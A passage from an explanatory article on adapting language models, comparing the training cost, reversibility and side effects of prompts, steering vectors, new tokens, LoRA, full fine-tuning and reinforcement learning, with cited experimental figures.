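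But combining parts does not always work. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on rotating-polygon problems by nearly 70 percentage points, from a baseline of 13%. When problems combined two trained skills, accuracy usually improved little or not at all. When they required a different strategy, it mostly stayed near zero. Sun and colleagues also found that their trained models did better on harder and combined problems than on problems that needed a new kind of solution.

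### What training costs

For Mistral 7B, the methods differ enormously in how many parameters a developer has to train and somewhat less in how easy they are to undo.

| Method | Numbers to train | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | Remove the text |
| Optimised steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | Stop adding it |
| New word | 4,096 | Leave the word out |
| Rank-8 LoRA | 3.4 million | Remove the separate update |
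| Full fine-tuning | About 7 billion | Reload a copy of the original |

Training fewer numbers does not reduce computing time in proportion, because the whole model still has to run on every example. Each pass through Park and colleagues' data took 50 to 54 minutes for a new word and 80 to 89 minutes for LoRA, although LoRA trained over 800 times as many numbers. Reinforcement learning needs no written solutions, but it needs a reliable way to check answers and many attempts. Chen and colleagues used about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each and 20 passes, or over a million attempts for one model.

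Developers may also want to make several changes at once. Ostermann and colleagues note that combining LoRA updates cleanly remains difficult. New words are easy to combine in one prompt, but they can also interfere with each other. When Park and colleagues used their two new words together, the score for child-friendly answers fell from 69.2% to 23.4%.

Fine-tuning can damage the ability it is meant to improve. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on mathematics lowered accuracy on a set of school problems from 86.8% to 80.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.6% to 57.6% in Gemma-2-2B. Steering Llama with an ordinary difference of means instead, which leaves the weights unchanged, lowered its accuracy even more, to 55.2%.

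A developer who measures only the first attempt may miss the damage from reinforcement learning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before finding a correct one. Stopping training earlier can avoid some of this loss. On two difficult mathematics tests, Chen and colleagues found that training for 20 passes instead of 5 raised average pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6%.
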